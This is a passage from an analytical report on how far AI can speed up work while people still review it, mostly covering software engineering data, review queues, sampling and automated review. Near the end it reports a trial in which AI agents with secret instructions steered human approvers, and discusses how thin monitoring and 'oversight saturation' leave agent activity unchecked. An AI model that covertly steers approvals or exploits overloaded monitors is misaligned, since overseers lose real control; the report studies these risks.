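A small irreplaceable step can limit the total speedup even when σ is high for everything else. Suppose that in the ten-hour task, 54 minutes of the human hour are easy to replace with AI work and the other six minutes are a compulsory approval. The approval is 1% of the original time, so the speedup cannot exceed 100. An average σ for the whole human hour would not show this limit. The limit rises if one approval can cover a larger job, which is Gustafson's point. It falls if the approval comes with a compulsory waiting period, which adds elapsed time without using human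 hours.

People also measure σ from changes much smaller than the ones they use it to predict. The table shows that a twofold improvement in the AI's part produces almost the same speedup at σ = 0 as at σ = 1, so it is hard to estimate σ from a speedup of that size. Where people spend their freed time is better evidence, because time moves towards the slow steps when σ is below 1 and towards the fast steps when it is above 1. Even a good estimate applies only to the range it came from. The easiest replacements probably come first. A few hundred tests may save most of the routine reading, while the next million don't help anyone decide whether the feature was a good idea. In that case σ falls as the mix becomes more uneven, and the true ceiling is lower than the formula gives. But over several years people can redesign the job around the fast step, which would raise σ.

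Estimates can also depend on how researchers define the inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the σ between researchers' labour and computing power at AI firms. Using total computing power for research as the input gave a σ of 2.58, which implies no ceiling. Using frontier experiments gave −0.10, which is within the margin of error of zero and implies a strict ceiling. The paper warns that much of the variation comes from firms increasing their computing power over time, and that cause and effect may run in both directions.

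### What to ask of a claimed ceiling

A 10% human share limits the speedup to ten if σ is 0 and all the freed time moves to the human steps. At σ = 0.25, the ceiling is 2.15 if time cannot move and 21.5 if it can. The same formula applies to slow inputs other than people. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses it for AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Workers' freed time cannot add to that supply, so the ceiling for time that cannot move applies.

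An estimate can depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, even if it mentions no ceiling. METR (2026) describes a calculation in which AI cuts the time for some tasks by 80% and those tasks have a weight of 11%. Output rises by about 17% if σ = 1, just under 10% if σ = 0, and 44% if σ = 2. METR thinks the 17% is probably too high, because the 80% saving comes from the requests people make to Claude, which may not be typical of the wider tasks they belong to.

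A reader should therefore ask which σ the claim assumes and whether freed time can go to the steps people still do. If the source doesn't give a σ, they can ask how many minutes of human time a finished piece of work would still need if AI work were free and unlimited.

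## How much faster is software work when people still review it?

Software engineering is the best place to test these limits because programmers took up AI early and their tools record when someone wrote a change, who reviewed it and when it reached users. A programmer typically saves work in small steps called commits, then opens a pull request, a proposal to add a change to the shared code. A colleague reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections. Approved changes later go out to users in a release. AI agents now write much of the code and can open pull requests, but people usually still decide what to build and often review the result.

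### The share of the week spent writing code

If AI took over only the writing of code, the share of time engineers used to spend on it would limit the overall speedup. Published estimates of that share run from about 11% to 43%. LogicStar's *Even Perfect Code Generation Leaves 80% of Engineering Untouched* (2026), by the head of a company that builds code-review tools, compares four of them. In 2024, Microsoft Research asked 484 developers how they divided their week among sixteen activities, and they reported spending about 11% of it writing new features. The market researcher IDC put coding at 16%, and two software companies, Sonar and Infragistics, put it at 32% and 43%.

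The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* gives two more figures. Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and measured a median of 52 minutes of coding a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. The consultancy Bain estimated that writing and testing code make up 25% to 35% of the software development process. The table gives the maximum overall speedup for each share if AI does that work instantly.

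| Estimate | What it counts | Share of time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software.com | Coding | 11% | 1.12 |
| Microsoft Research | Writing new features | 11% | 1.12 |
| Microsoft Research | New features and debugging | 20% | 1.25 |
| IDC | Coding | 16% | 1.19 |
| Bain | Writing and testing code | 25–35% | 1.33–1.54 |
| Sonar | Writing code | 32% | 1.47 |
| Sonar | Writing, testing, maintaining and securing code | 67% | 3.03 |
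| Infragistics | Coding | 43% | 1.75 |

The estimates differ mostly because "coding" can mean only typing new code or can include debugging, testing and reading. LogicStar uses 20%, which gives a ceiling of 1.25. That is reasonable for a tool that only writes code, but agents also run tests and fix bugs. In the two Sonar rows, the ceiling doubles if AI takes over maintaining code as well as writing it.

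Reviewing code took about 5% of the week in the Microsoft survey. If review had been the only human step left, the maximum speedup would have been 20-fold. Communication and meetings took 12%, and eleven smaller activities together took more than half the week. Based on these older figures, review was a minor constraint, and it becomes the main one only if AI adds to the review work.

Review matters more for elapsed time. LogicStar cites figures from LinearB, a company that analyses engineering data, showing that the average team takes seven days to finish a change and that review takes up four of them. Even if everything else took no time, the change would still take four days, a speedup of only 1.75 times. Those four days probably include waiting as well as reading. In the same data, a pull request from an AI agent typically waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to pick it up, compared with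 201 minutes for one written by a person.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain from AI remains by the time software is released. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a finished pull request.

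The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool. They used that developer's record from the same week a year earlier, because many non-adopters were probably using AI in private by the time of the comparison. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the three effects, as the researchers do.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
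|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none reported | 1.3 times |

A developer using all three therefore makes 180% more commits but publishes only 30% more releases. Autonomous agents cannot publish releases, so the 30% is the sum of the gains from the other two. Among supervised agents, the gain in releases was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, about 1% for GitHub's own agent and close to zero for OpenAI's Codex. The last two figures are not reliably different from zero.

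The researchers explain this shrinkage with their staged model from the previous section. If one stage produces A times as much as before, the next stage produces

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ) times as much

ρ depends on σ as in the previous section, and θ is the weight on what arrives from the earlier stage. The researchers fitted the formula to the autocomplete figures alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Starting from 3.28 times as many lines, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files (1.51 measured), 1.30 times as many commits (1.36), 1.19 times as many pull requests (1.11), 1.13 times as many projects (1.14) and 1.09 times as many releases (1.10).

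With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.4%, barely more than the 9.1% the formula gives for autocomplete. Autocomplete had therefore already achieved nearly all the gain available from writing code faster. The larger gain from supervised agents must come from help at later stages, such as assembling commits and pull requests, as the researchers also conclude. They expect the gap between code written and software shipped to narrow as tools take over more of those stages.

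One blogger applied Amdahl's formula to the results of Demirer and colleagues. The blogger took the rise in commits as the speedup of the coding step and the rise in releases as the speedup of the whole. By this measure, AI had sped up 35% of the work with autocomplete, 32% with supervised agents and 36% with all the tools together. A share of 35% would limit the overall speedup to 1.54 times. The blogger found it striking that the share stayed so nearly constant across three generations of tools, but that result depends on using commits to measure coding. With lines of code instead, the share rises from 13% to 19% to 24%, and the highest limit is 1.32 times.

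The estimate of σ is also fragile. A low σ produces a steep loss at the first stage and smaller losses later. The autocomplete figures fit this pattern, with the gain dropping from 228% for lines to 51% for files. But the same drop would appear if AI merely made people write longer code, even with no shortage of human effort. When the formula starts from files instead of lines, σ = 1 with θ = 0.65 fits the remaining four figures as closely as σ = 0.25 with θ = 0.75, and at σ = 1 the speedup has no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordy code is less of a concern with autocomplete because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, but they also describe the whole exercise as suggestive.

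The people in the sample also change from stage to stage. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published at least one in the weeks before adoption. Of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters in the commit analysis, 2,800 qualified. These developers are probably more active than average, and for supervised agents, commits rose 62% among the most active quarter of developers but 217% among the least active. Some of the drop from commits to releases could come from comparing different people. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers found that gains shrank in the same pattern across levels of earlier activity.

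Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline. Yet total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or users may not have found them yet, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

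### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

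The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This raw increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. The researchers' main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, which comes from comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. About 12% came at first use, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more.

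Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, estimate average gains of 14% and 18%, though the 18% could be due to chance. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are confident that AI raised the number of pull requests, but much less sure by how much.

People may game a public target, so the researchers checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. As the researchers say, these results don't show what the additional code was worth.

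A doubling is above every ceiling in the table of time shares except the one that hands AI the upkeep of code too. It was possible partly because the human work per pull request did not stay fixed. Company-wide, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company closed the gap mainly with software:

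| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, barely faster than the number of reviewers, while approvals without comment grew about 3.1-fold. If the company had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests with the same amount of careful review, total volume could have grown only about 1.7-fold. The rest of the growth came from changes that nobody commented on, many of which no person reviewed.

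Coarse measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. In the two weeks after making an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when reviewers approve without comment, and the researchers note that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain.

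Changes that still got a careful human review did not speed up. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall time to finish a change came back down in 2026 because more changes skipped careful review. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size, author and month.

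He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound for the industry. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use, its managers pushed adoption hard, and it had many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, AI adoption raised a developer's pull requests by 44%. In older repositories, the rise was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

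Other organisations have also reduced human review, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, the same as before agents existed. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors they call "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The decline in review therefore seems concentrated among a few heavy users, at least in these projects.

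### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down, while the GitHub and company data showed gains. In the trial, 16 developers did 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. According to LogicStar, the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and, after finishing, still believed it had made them 20% faster.

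A 19% increase in time is a speedup of 0.84. The margin of error ranges from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been very small. The developers also knew their code unusually well, so the AI had less to add, and the tools date from early 2025. He and colleagues measured a small gain in old repositories, and they see the two results as consistent.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22, and new recruits took 4% less, a speedup of 1.04. Both margins of error include a slowdown.

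METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable as a guide to current productivity. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they might have had to do them by hand. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so the estimates are likely too low. METR also paid less than before and had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that developers probably gain more from AI in early 2026 than they did a year earlier, but that its data is "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

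After its trial was compromised, METR surveyed 349 technical workers in May 2026. LogicStar reports that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR looked at the public output of some who reported the largest gains and judged several of the claims overstated. The gap between speed and value fits the "Cadillac tasks" described in the previous section. Both numbers are self-reports, and participants in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so a claimed gain of 1.4 times could easily be no gain.

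### Surveys and delivery data

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys technology workers about how quickly and reliably their teams deliver software. Its 2024 report linked each 25-point rise in AI adoption to a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. The 2025 report covers nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom use AI. It linked AI adoption to higher throughput but still to less stable delivery. Teams that adopt AI differ in other ways, so neither report shows what AI caused. It is also hard to treat either report as evidence of a fixed limit, because the link with throughput reversed within a year.

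Several companies that sell engineering tools have published larger datasets. Faros AI, using data from more than 10,000 developers, found that teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose 91% and they merged 31% more pull requests with no review. CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, found that activity on developers' separate working copies of the code rose 59% in a year, while activity on the shared copy fell for the median team. These results match the shrinkage that Demirer and colleagues found, though the companies profit from the problems they describe.

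In LinearB's sample of 4,800 organisations, teams accepted 32.7% of AI-written pull requests and 84.4% of those written by hand. At the company with the doubling target, which He and colleagues studied, teams merged AI-written and other pull requests at about the same rate. Differences in how people label pull requests as AI-written, in the quality of the tools or in the strictness of reviewers may explain some of the gap. As with the failed drafts in GDPval, each rejected pull request adds reviewing time and lowers the ceiling on speedup.

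### Is review what limits the gains?

The company study gives the best evidence that review slows work down. Code arrived faster, but the number of careful reviews barely grew faster than the number of reviewers, and changes that went through careful review took longer. AI-written changes were sent back for correction no more often than others, so extra corrections don't explain the delay. The long waits for a reviewer that LinearB found suggest that other companies also have a shortage of reviewers.

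But a lack of hours doesn't fully explain the shortage. The median reviewer at the company commented on about three pull requests a month, both before and after the surge, which is hardly a full load even allowing for the code they read without commenting. Reviewers might have done more if their managers had rewarded reviews as they rewarded merged pull requests. Instead, the company accepted less review per pull request, and output kept rising. Anyone who assumed the old amount of review was fixed would have predicted a lower limit on output than the company actually met.

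The GitHub data is limited evidence about review, because Demirer and colleagues inferred the human part of the work from how much the gains shrank and did not measure review time. That part also includes design, testing, deciding whether a project is worth publishing, and everything else between writing code and releasing it. A hobbyist who abandons a half-finished app reduces the releases in the data just as a slow reviewer does.

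Some of the gap may close with time. In the GitHub data, releases rise gradually after adoption, as one would expect if a release comes months after the code. Developers may also get better at using the tools. A study by He and colleagues found gains of 1.51 times after three months of use and 1.99 times after nine. However, Demirer and colleagues credit better models more than practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, gains jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model. Gains from autocomplete, whose model stayed the same during the period they studied, did not grow. The study by He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because heavier use and new models arrived together. When they tested a made-up model release in a month that had none, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

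Low-value output is a serious rival explanation. If the extra code is worth less than what people would have written anyway, the increase should shrink before it reaches users, even with unlimited reviewers. This fits the app store evidence well, since the number of apps grew but use did not, and it also fits METR's survey. But it does not explain why careful reviews at the company slowed down, and low-value changes still take up reviewers' time.

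The measures may also exaggerate how much the gain shrinks between writing code and releasing it. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates line counts. Release counts can understate the gain because one release may hold many changes, so a team that publishes monthly could ship three times as many features without adding a release. A 30% rise in releases could therefore accompany a much larger rise in what users receive, although the flat usage figures don't suggest one. Pull requests have the opposite problem, since their number can double while the software hardly improves.

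The evidence suggests that the human steps between writing code and shipping it limit the speedup, and that review is an important part of that limit in companies that produce a lot of AI code. It does not establish the size of the limit. The ceilings from time surveys range from 1.12 to 3.03, the σ of 0.25 depends heavily on counting lines, and the company that doubled its pull requests did so partly by reviewing less.

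None of these studies changed the amount of review while keeping the AI tools the same. A company could do that by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams. If review is the limit, those teams should ship more software that people use. If the extra code is mostly of low value, they should ship about the same amount and reject the rest sooner.

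## How far can people cut the time they spend checking?

The company that doubled its pull requests got there partly by reviewing less, and anyone who runs many agents faces the same choice between reviewing less and letting changes pile up. Suppose one person directs several agents and spends 30 minutes checking each change, which allows 16 checks in an eight-hour day. If each agent finishes four changes a day, five agents produce 20, and four of those wait. Fifty agents produce 200, and 184 wait, because the person can still check only 16. After a five-day week with fifty agents, the backlog is 920 changes, which would take the reviewer more than 11 weeks to check. Faster agents wouldn't help, since a single agent working ten times faster would produce 40 changes a day, more than twice what the person can check.

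Delays build up well before the reviewer runs out of time. In the queueing model of Bartolucci and Vivo, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here u is the fraction of the reviewer's day that reviews fill, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The following waits assume c = 1. A reviewer who receives eight changes a day is busy half the time, and each change waits half an hour on average. At 14.4 changes a day the average wait is 4.5 working hours, and at 15.2 it is 9.5. At 16 or more, the queue grows without limit. Short waits therefore require some slack in the reviewer's day, or a rule that stops agents from starting new work while the queue is long.

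Agents also need answers while they work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who can answer at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have settled alone may delay one that only the person can settle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the management term "span of control" for the number of agents one expert can reliably oversee. According to the paper, this number depends on the task and on how many errors the organisation will accept.

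People handle far more than 16 changes a day by spending less time on each. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, describes a user of a system that runs 20 to 30 agents at once. With intense, unbroken concentration, this user went from 5 pull requests in three hours to 36 in four hours, or one about every seven minutes, including the time to direct the agents.

### Gustafson's law

At Sandia National Laboratories, where Gustafson worked, three simulations ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. The sequential part of these programs was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula predicts a speedup of only about 110 to 200. The actual speedups were higher because the researchers had enlarged the simulations along with the machine. Loading the program and reading its data took about as long as before, so the processors could share nearly all the extra work.

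Gustafson's law, which he credits to his colleague E. Barsis, measures the sequential share in the new run instead of the old one. For work with AI, let h′ be the fraction of the new working time that goes on human steps, and let s be the AI's speed as before:

speedup = h′ + (1 − h′)·s

Suppose a person spends 2.4 hours of an eight-hour day on human steps and the AI works for the other 5.6 hours at ten times human speed. Then h′ is 0.3 and the speedup is 7.3. If the AI works at 100 times human speed, the speedup is 70.3. For the same two AI speeds, Amdahl's formula with h = 0.3 gives speedups of 2.70 and 3.26.

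The two formulas agree once they describe the same job. The larger amount of work done in a day with AI at ten times human speed would have taken 58.4 hours by hand. The 2.4 hours of human steps are 4.1% of that, and Amdahl's formula with h = 0.041 also gives a speedup of 7.3. In Gustafson's law, the human share shrinks because the job has grown.

Gustafson's law rescues the speedup when human time per day stays the same whatever the output. Someone who tunes the settings of a machine-learning model might spend an hour choosing the goal and an hour reading the ranked results, whether the AI has tried 100 combinations or 100,000. It fails for the reviewer with the 30-minute changes, whose time grows with every change. Most jobs mix the two. If a person spends F hours a day on fixed duties and v hours on each change, a day of D hours allows at most

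(D − F)/v changes

With one fixed hour a day and 30 minutes of checking per change, the limit is 14 changes a day. Cutting the checking to three minutes per change raises the limit to 140. The limit disappears only when v, the checking time per change, is zero. In Liang's model, human effort grows with the size of the task, and v never reaches zero while the work contains anything new to the AI.

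Human steps can also return when a team takes on bigger jobs. Mathews expects a repeating cycle in which the human share falls as a team automates its checks, then jumps when the team uses the time saved to attempt something harder that needs new decisions. He gives no measurements, but this pattern would explain why reviewers could stay busy even as a team keeps automating its reviews.

### Tests and proofs

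People can cut v the most by letting a machine do the checking. At Mathews's company, Electric, an agent applied a communication protocol change across 67 files, including client libraries in ten programming languages, in 20 to 30 minutes. Automated tests checked every version against the specification, and Mathews spent a few minutes on the pull request. By his account, reviewing the change by hand would have taken hours.

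Someone has to write the tests first. If a suite takes 40 hours to write and cuts the review of each change from 30 minutes to five, it takes 96 changes, or six days of a full-time reviewer's work, to save the time spent writing it. Mathews recommends turning each human correction into a new test, so that nobody has to make the same correction twice. He concedes that this works well for bugs and ambiguous instructions but badly for questions of taste or decisions nobody has faced before.

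Software can do much of the checking of a mathematical proof. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced so much text that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it. Nobody has to, because software can verify the final proof step by step. People still need to confirm that the statement the software verified is the one mathematicians were asking about. That takes far less reading, but an error there would mean that the proof doesn't answer the original question.

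### AI reviewers

Most work has no complete test, so many teams have another AI review it. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes to its code before they merge. The company examined past failures of claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them before those bugs reached users.

That leaves two thirds of those bugs uncaught. The full set had already slipped past the checks Anthropic used at the time, so these bugs were probably harder to spot than an average bug. Catching a third of them is a real gain on top of the existing checks. But the finding gives no estimate of what would happen if the AI replaced human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught and the AI might have missed. It also doesn't include a count of false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

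Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and human review catches 80% of the faults, so 1% of changes ship with a fault. A second reviewer who also catches 80%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would reduce that to 0.2%. If the second reviewer misses the same faults as the first, the figure stays at 1%. The benefit of an AI reviewer therefore depends on how often it catches faults that the human reviewer misses. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises a similar problem when one model writes a change and another approves it, because it is unclear what independent evidence remains.

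Developers have partly solved this problem by having AI do some of the checking. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, review was the work they handed over most. Some used models from different companies to check one another. Others ran separate passes for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single general review tended to produce generic advice. One developer still read the code after several rounds of AI review because they thought agents and people catch different errors.

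By contrast, *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost, and that keeping a human reviewer for AI-written code creates a bottleneck without giving real assurance. Its evidence includes AI security scanners that outperform many human reviewers on standard tests. The bottleneck argument is strong, as the 16-a-day reviewer shows. The quality argument is weaker because standard tests check for known flaws, while the most damaging faults in production are often ones nobody anticipated. Anthropic's reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind the company's own incidents.

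### Checking a sample

A team can also leave some changes unread. In the same example, 5% of changes are faulty, review catches 80% of faults, and agents repair those. With full review, the team ships 16 changes a day, of which 1% are faulty. That is 0.16 faults a day, or about one every six working days.

If the reviewer reads one change in five, chosen at random, throughput rises to 80 changes a day. Review still catches 80% of the faults in the changes it covers, but that is only 16% of all faults, so 4.2% of shipped changes are faulty. That makes 3.36 faults a day, 21 times as many as before, because the volume is 5 times higher and the fault rate is 4.2 times higher.

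| What the person reviews | Changes shipped per day | Faulty share | Faults shipped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 16 | 1.0% | 0.16 |
| One in five, at random | 80 | 4.2% | 3.36 |
| One in ten, at random | 160 | 4.6% | 7.36 |
| The riskiest tenth | 160 | 2.6% | 4.16 |

Whether the extra volume is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault does. Reading one change in five adds 64 unread changes a day, and one in 20 of those is faulty. The team gains as long as the harm from one fault is less than the value of 20 changes. That may be true for an internal dashboard but is very unlikely for a payments system. To ship 80 changes a day with no more faults than under full review, the agents' fault rate would have to fall from one in 20 attempts to one in 420.

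Checking a random sample is more useful for measuring faults than for stopping them. The reviewer still reads 16 changes a day and finds about 13 faults in a month of 20 working days. If the monthly number of faults doubles, the team knows the agents have got worse and can go back to reading every change.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the team can guess which changes are dangerous. Meta uses a model that scores each code change by its chance of causing a failure in production. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the model's accuracy in which the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause failures. If that held for all faults, a person who read only that tenth would catch 48% of them, compared with 8% from a random tenth.

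Meta uses the score in its RADAR system, which approves some changes with no human review. A change must first come from an approved source and pass fixed rules. Its risk score must then fall below a threshold. Finally, an AI reviewer must find no sign of risk and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes written by agents then wait for a set period in which a person can reject them. An agent's standard task qualifies only if its changes caused no production failures in the previous 60 days. A person always reviews code that falls under financial-reporting law.

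Meta's RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production failures at a fiftieth of the usual rate. The median change spent 35% less time in review. Meta chose the changes because they looked harmless, so the comparison shows that a company can find a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, not that automated review is safer than human review.

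### Approving plans or outcomes

People can also approve work in larger units. A person who takes 30 minutes to approve the plan for a project of 20 changes can approve 16 plans in an eight-hour day, covering 320 changes. Checking the plan catches projects with the wrong goal, but not faults in the code written afterward. If 5% of the changes have a fault, tests or AI reviewers would have to find 16 faults a day.

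A person can instead approve outcomes, trying the finished product and sending it back if it fails, without reading how the AI built it. This suits work that is easy to judge and undo, but a security hole may not show in a demonstration, and some actions, such as sending a payment, are hard to reverse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not help when agents take irreversible actions.

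Approval can also become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. When an agent selects the alternatives and writes the plan, the person who approves it may have less influence over the decision than the procedure suggests.

In the most extreme case, people review only what an automated monitor flags. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate covers monitoring for unsafe behaviour, so staff may still read much of the resulting code. Reviewing only flagged activity takes very little human time on an ordinary day, but it can fail when many flags arrive at once. If an incident set off 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, the backlog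 would take almost two years to clear. A company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency, though Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough if the emergency were severe.

### When reviewers check less than they should

The sampling arithmetic assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the changes they read, however many changes are waiting. But the catch rate can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. If it drops to 60%, 2% of all changes will get through full review with a fault, instead of 1%.

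Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. The typical review arrived 13.5 hours after the pull request opened, up from 3.9, probably because of longer queues. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell. The researchers suspect that reviewers had grown used to approving, but they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was reasonable.

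Reviewers may also check less because it is the sensible response to a queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer reads a draft only if its estimated risk of error exceeds

cost of an hour of the reviewer's time / (review skill × cost of a missed error)

Time spent on review also delays everything else in the queue. Suppose a missed error does as much harm as losing ten hours, and each hour of review removes about 86% of the remaining risk (a skill of 2 in the model). If an hour of review delays other tasks by a total of one hour, the reviewer should read every draft with a risk above 5% and spend about 54 minutes on a draft with a 30% risk. If the queue is long and the total delay is four hours, the threshold rises to 20%, and the 30% draft gets 12 minutes. Busy periods often bring harder cases too, so reviewers may spend the least time on each draft when careful checking is most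 needed.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can check them. It warns that the problem can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails, and that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

In Qi and Wang's model, overrating the AI can lower total output, but underrating it does less harm. Workers who underrate the AI spend too long on each project and finish fewer, but their output still rises, more slowly, as the AI improves. A firm that pays for the AI on every project may even profit from this caution, since its workers run fewer projects and take more care over each.

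Qi and Wang consider two remedies. A firm can correct workers' beliefs about the AI, which helps most when they overrate it. It can also charge workers for part of the AI's cost, which discourages them from starting many projects and neglecting each one. Charging the full cost can raise profit when AI is cheap, but when it is expensive the firm has to bear more of the cost or workers will stop using it. These results come from a mathematical model, and Qi and Wang do not test them on real workers.

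### Choosing the human share by cost

A firm can often spend less by leaving some of the work to people than by automating all of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that AI accuracy improves with more data and computing power, but by less and less. Near-perfect accuracy can therefore cost many times more than good accuracy. A cost-minimising firm buys accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves, and pays people to do the rest.

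In a hypothetical case, a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages. An AI system that does 80% of it costs $10,000, one that does 95% costs $20,000, and one that does all of it costs $60,000. Adding the remaining wages gives totals of $30,000, $25,000 and $60,000, so the firm keeps people on 5% of the work. If ten firms split the cost of the system equally, each firm's totals become $21,000, $7,000 and $6,000, and full automation is cheapest.

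Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, AI that interprets images, across 420 tasks in 263 US occupations. They estimate that when each firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, and that most of the saving comes from partial automation. The share rises sharply when one system serves a whole economy. They expect the same logic to hold for language models. However, firms can adapt a language model at much lower cost when it already performs many tasks well without further training, so the 11% estimate is a poor guide to office work or programming.

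Their model minimises cost, and a firm that cares about speed might choose differently. In the invented example, keeping people on 5% of the work limits the speedup to 20 times, if those tasks account for 5% of the original time. Each further percentage point of human work the firm removes saves the same $1,000 in wages but raises the limit by more than the one before. Cutting the human share from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 10 to 20 times, and cutting it to 1% raises the limit to 100 times. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to push competing AI companies to remove the last human steps even when there are good safety reasons to keep them.

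### Why people still approve the work

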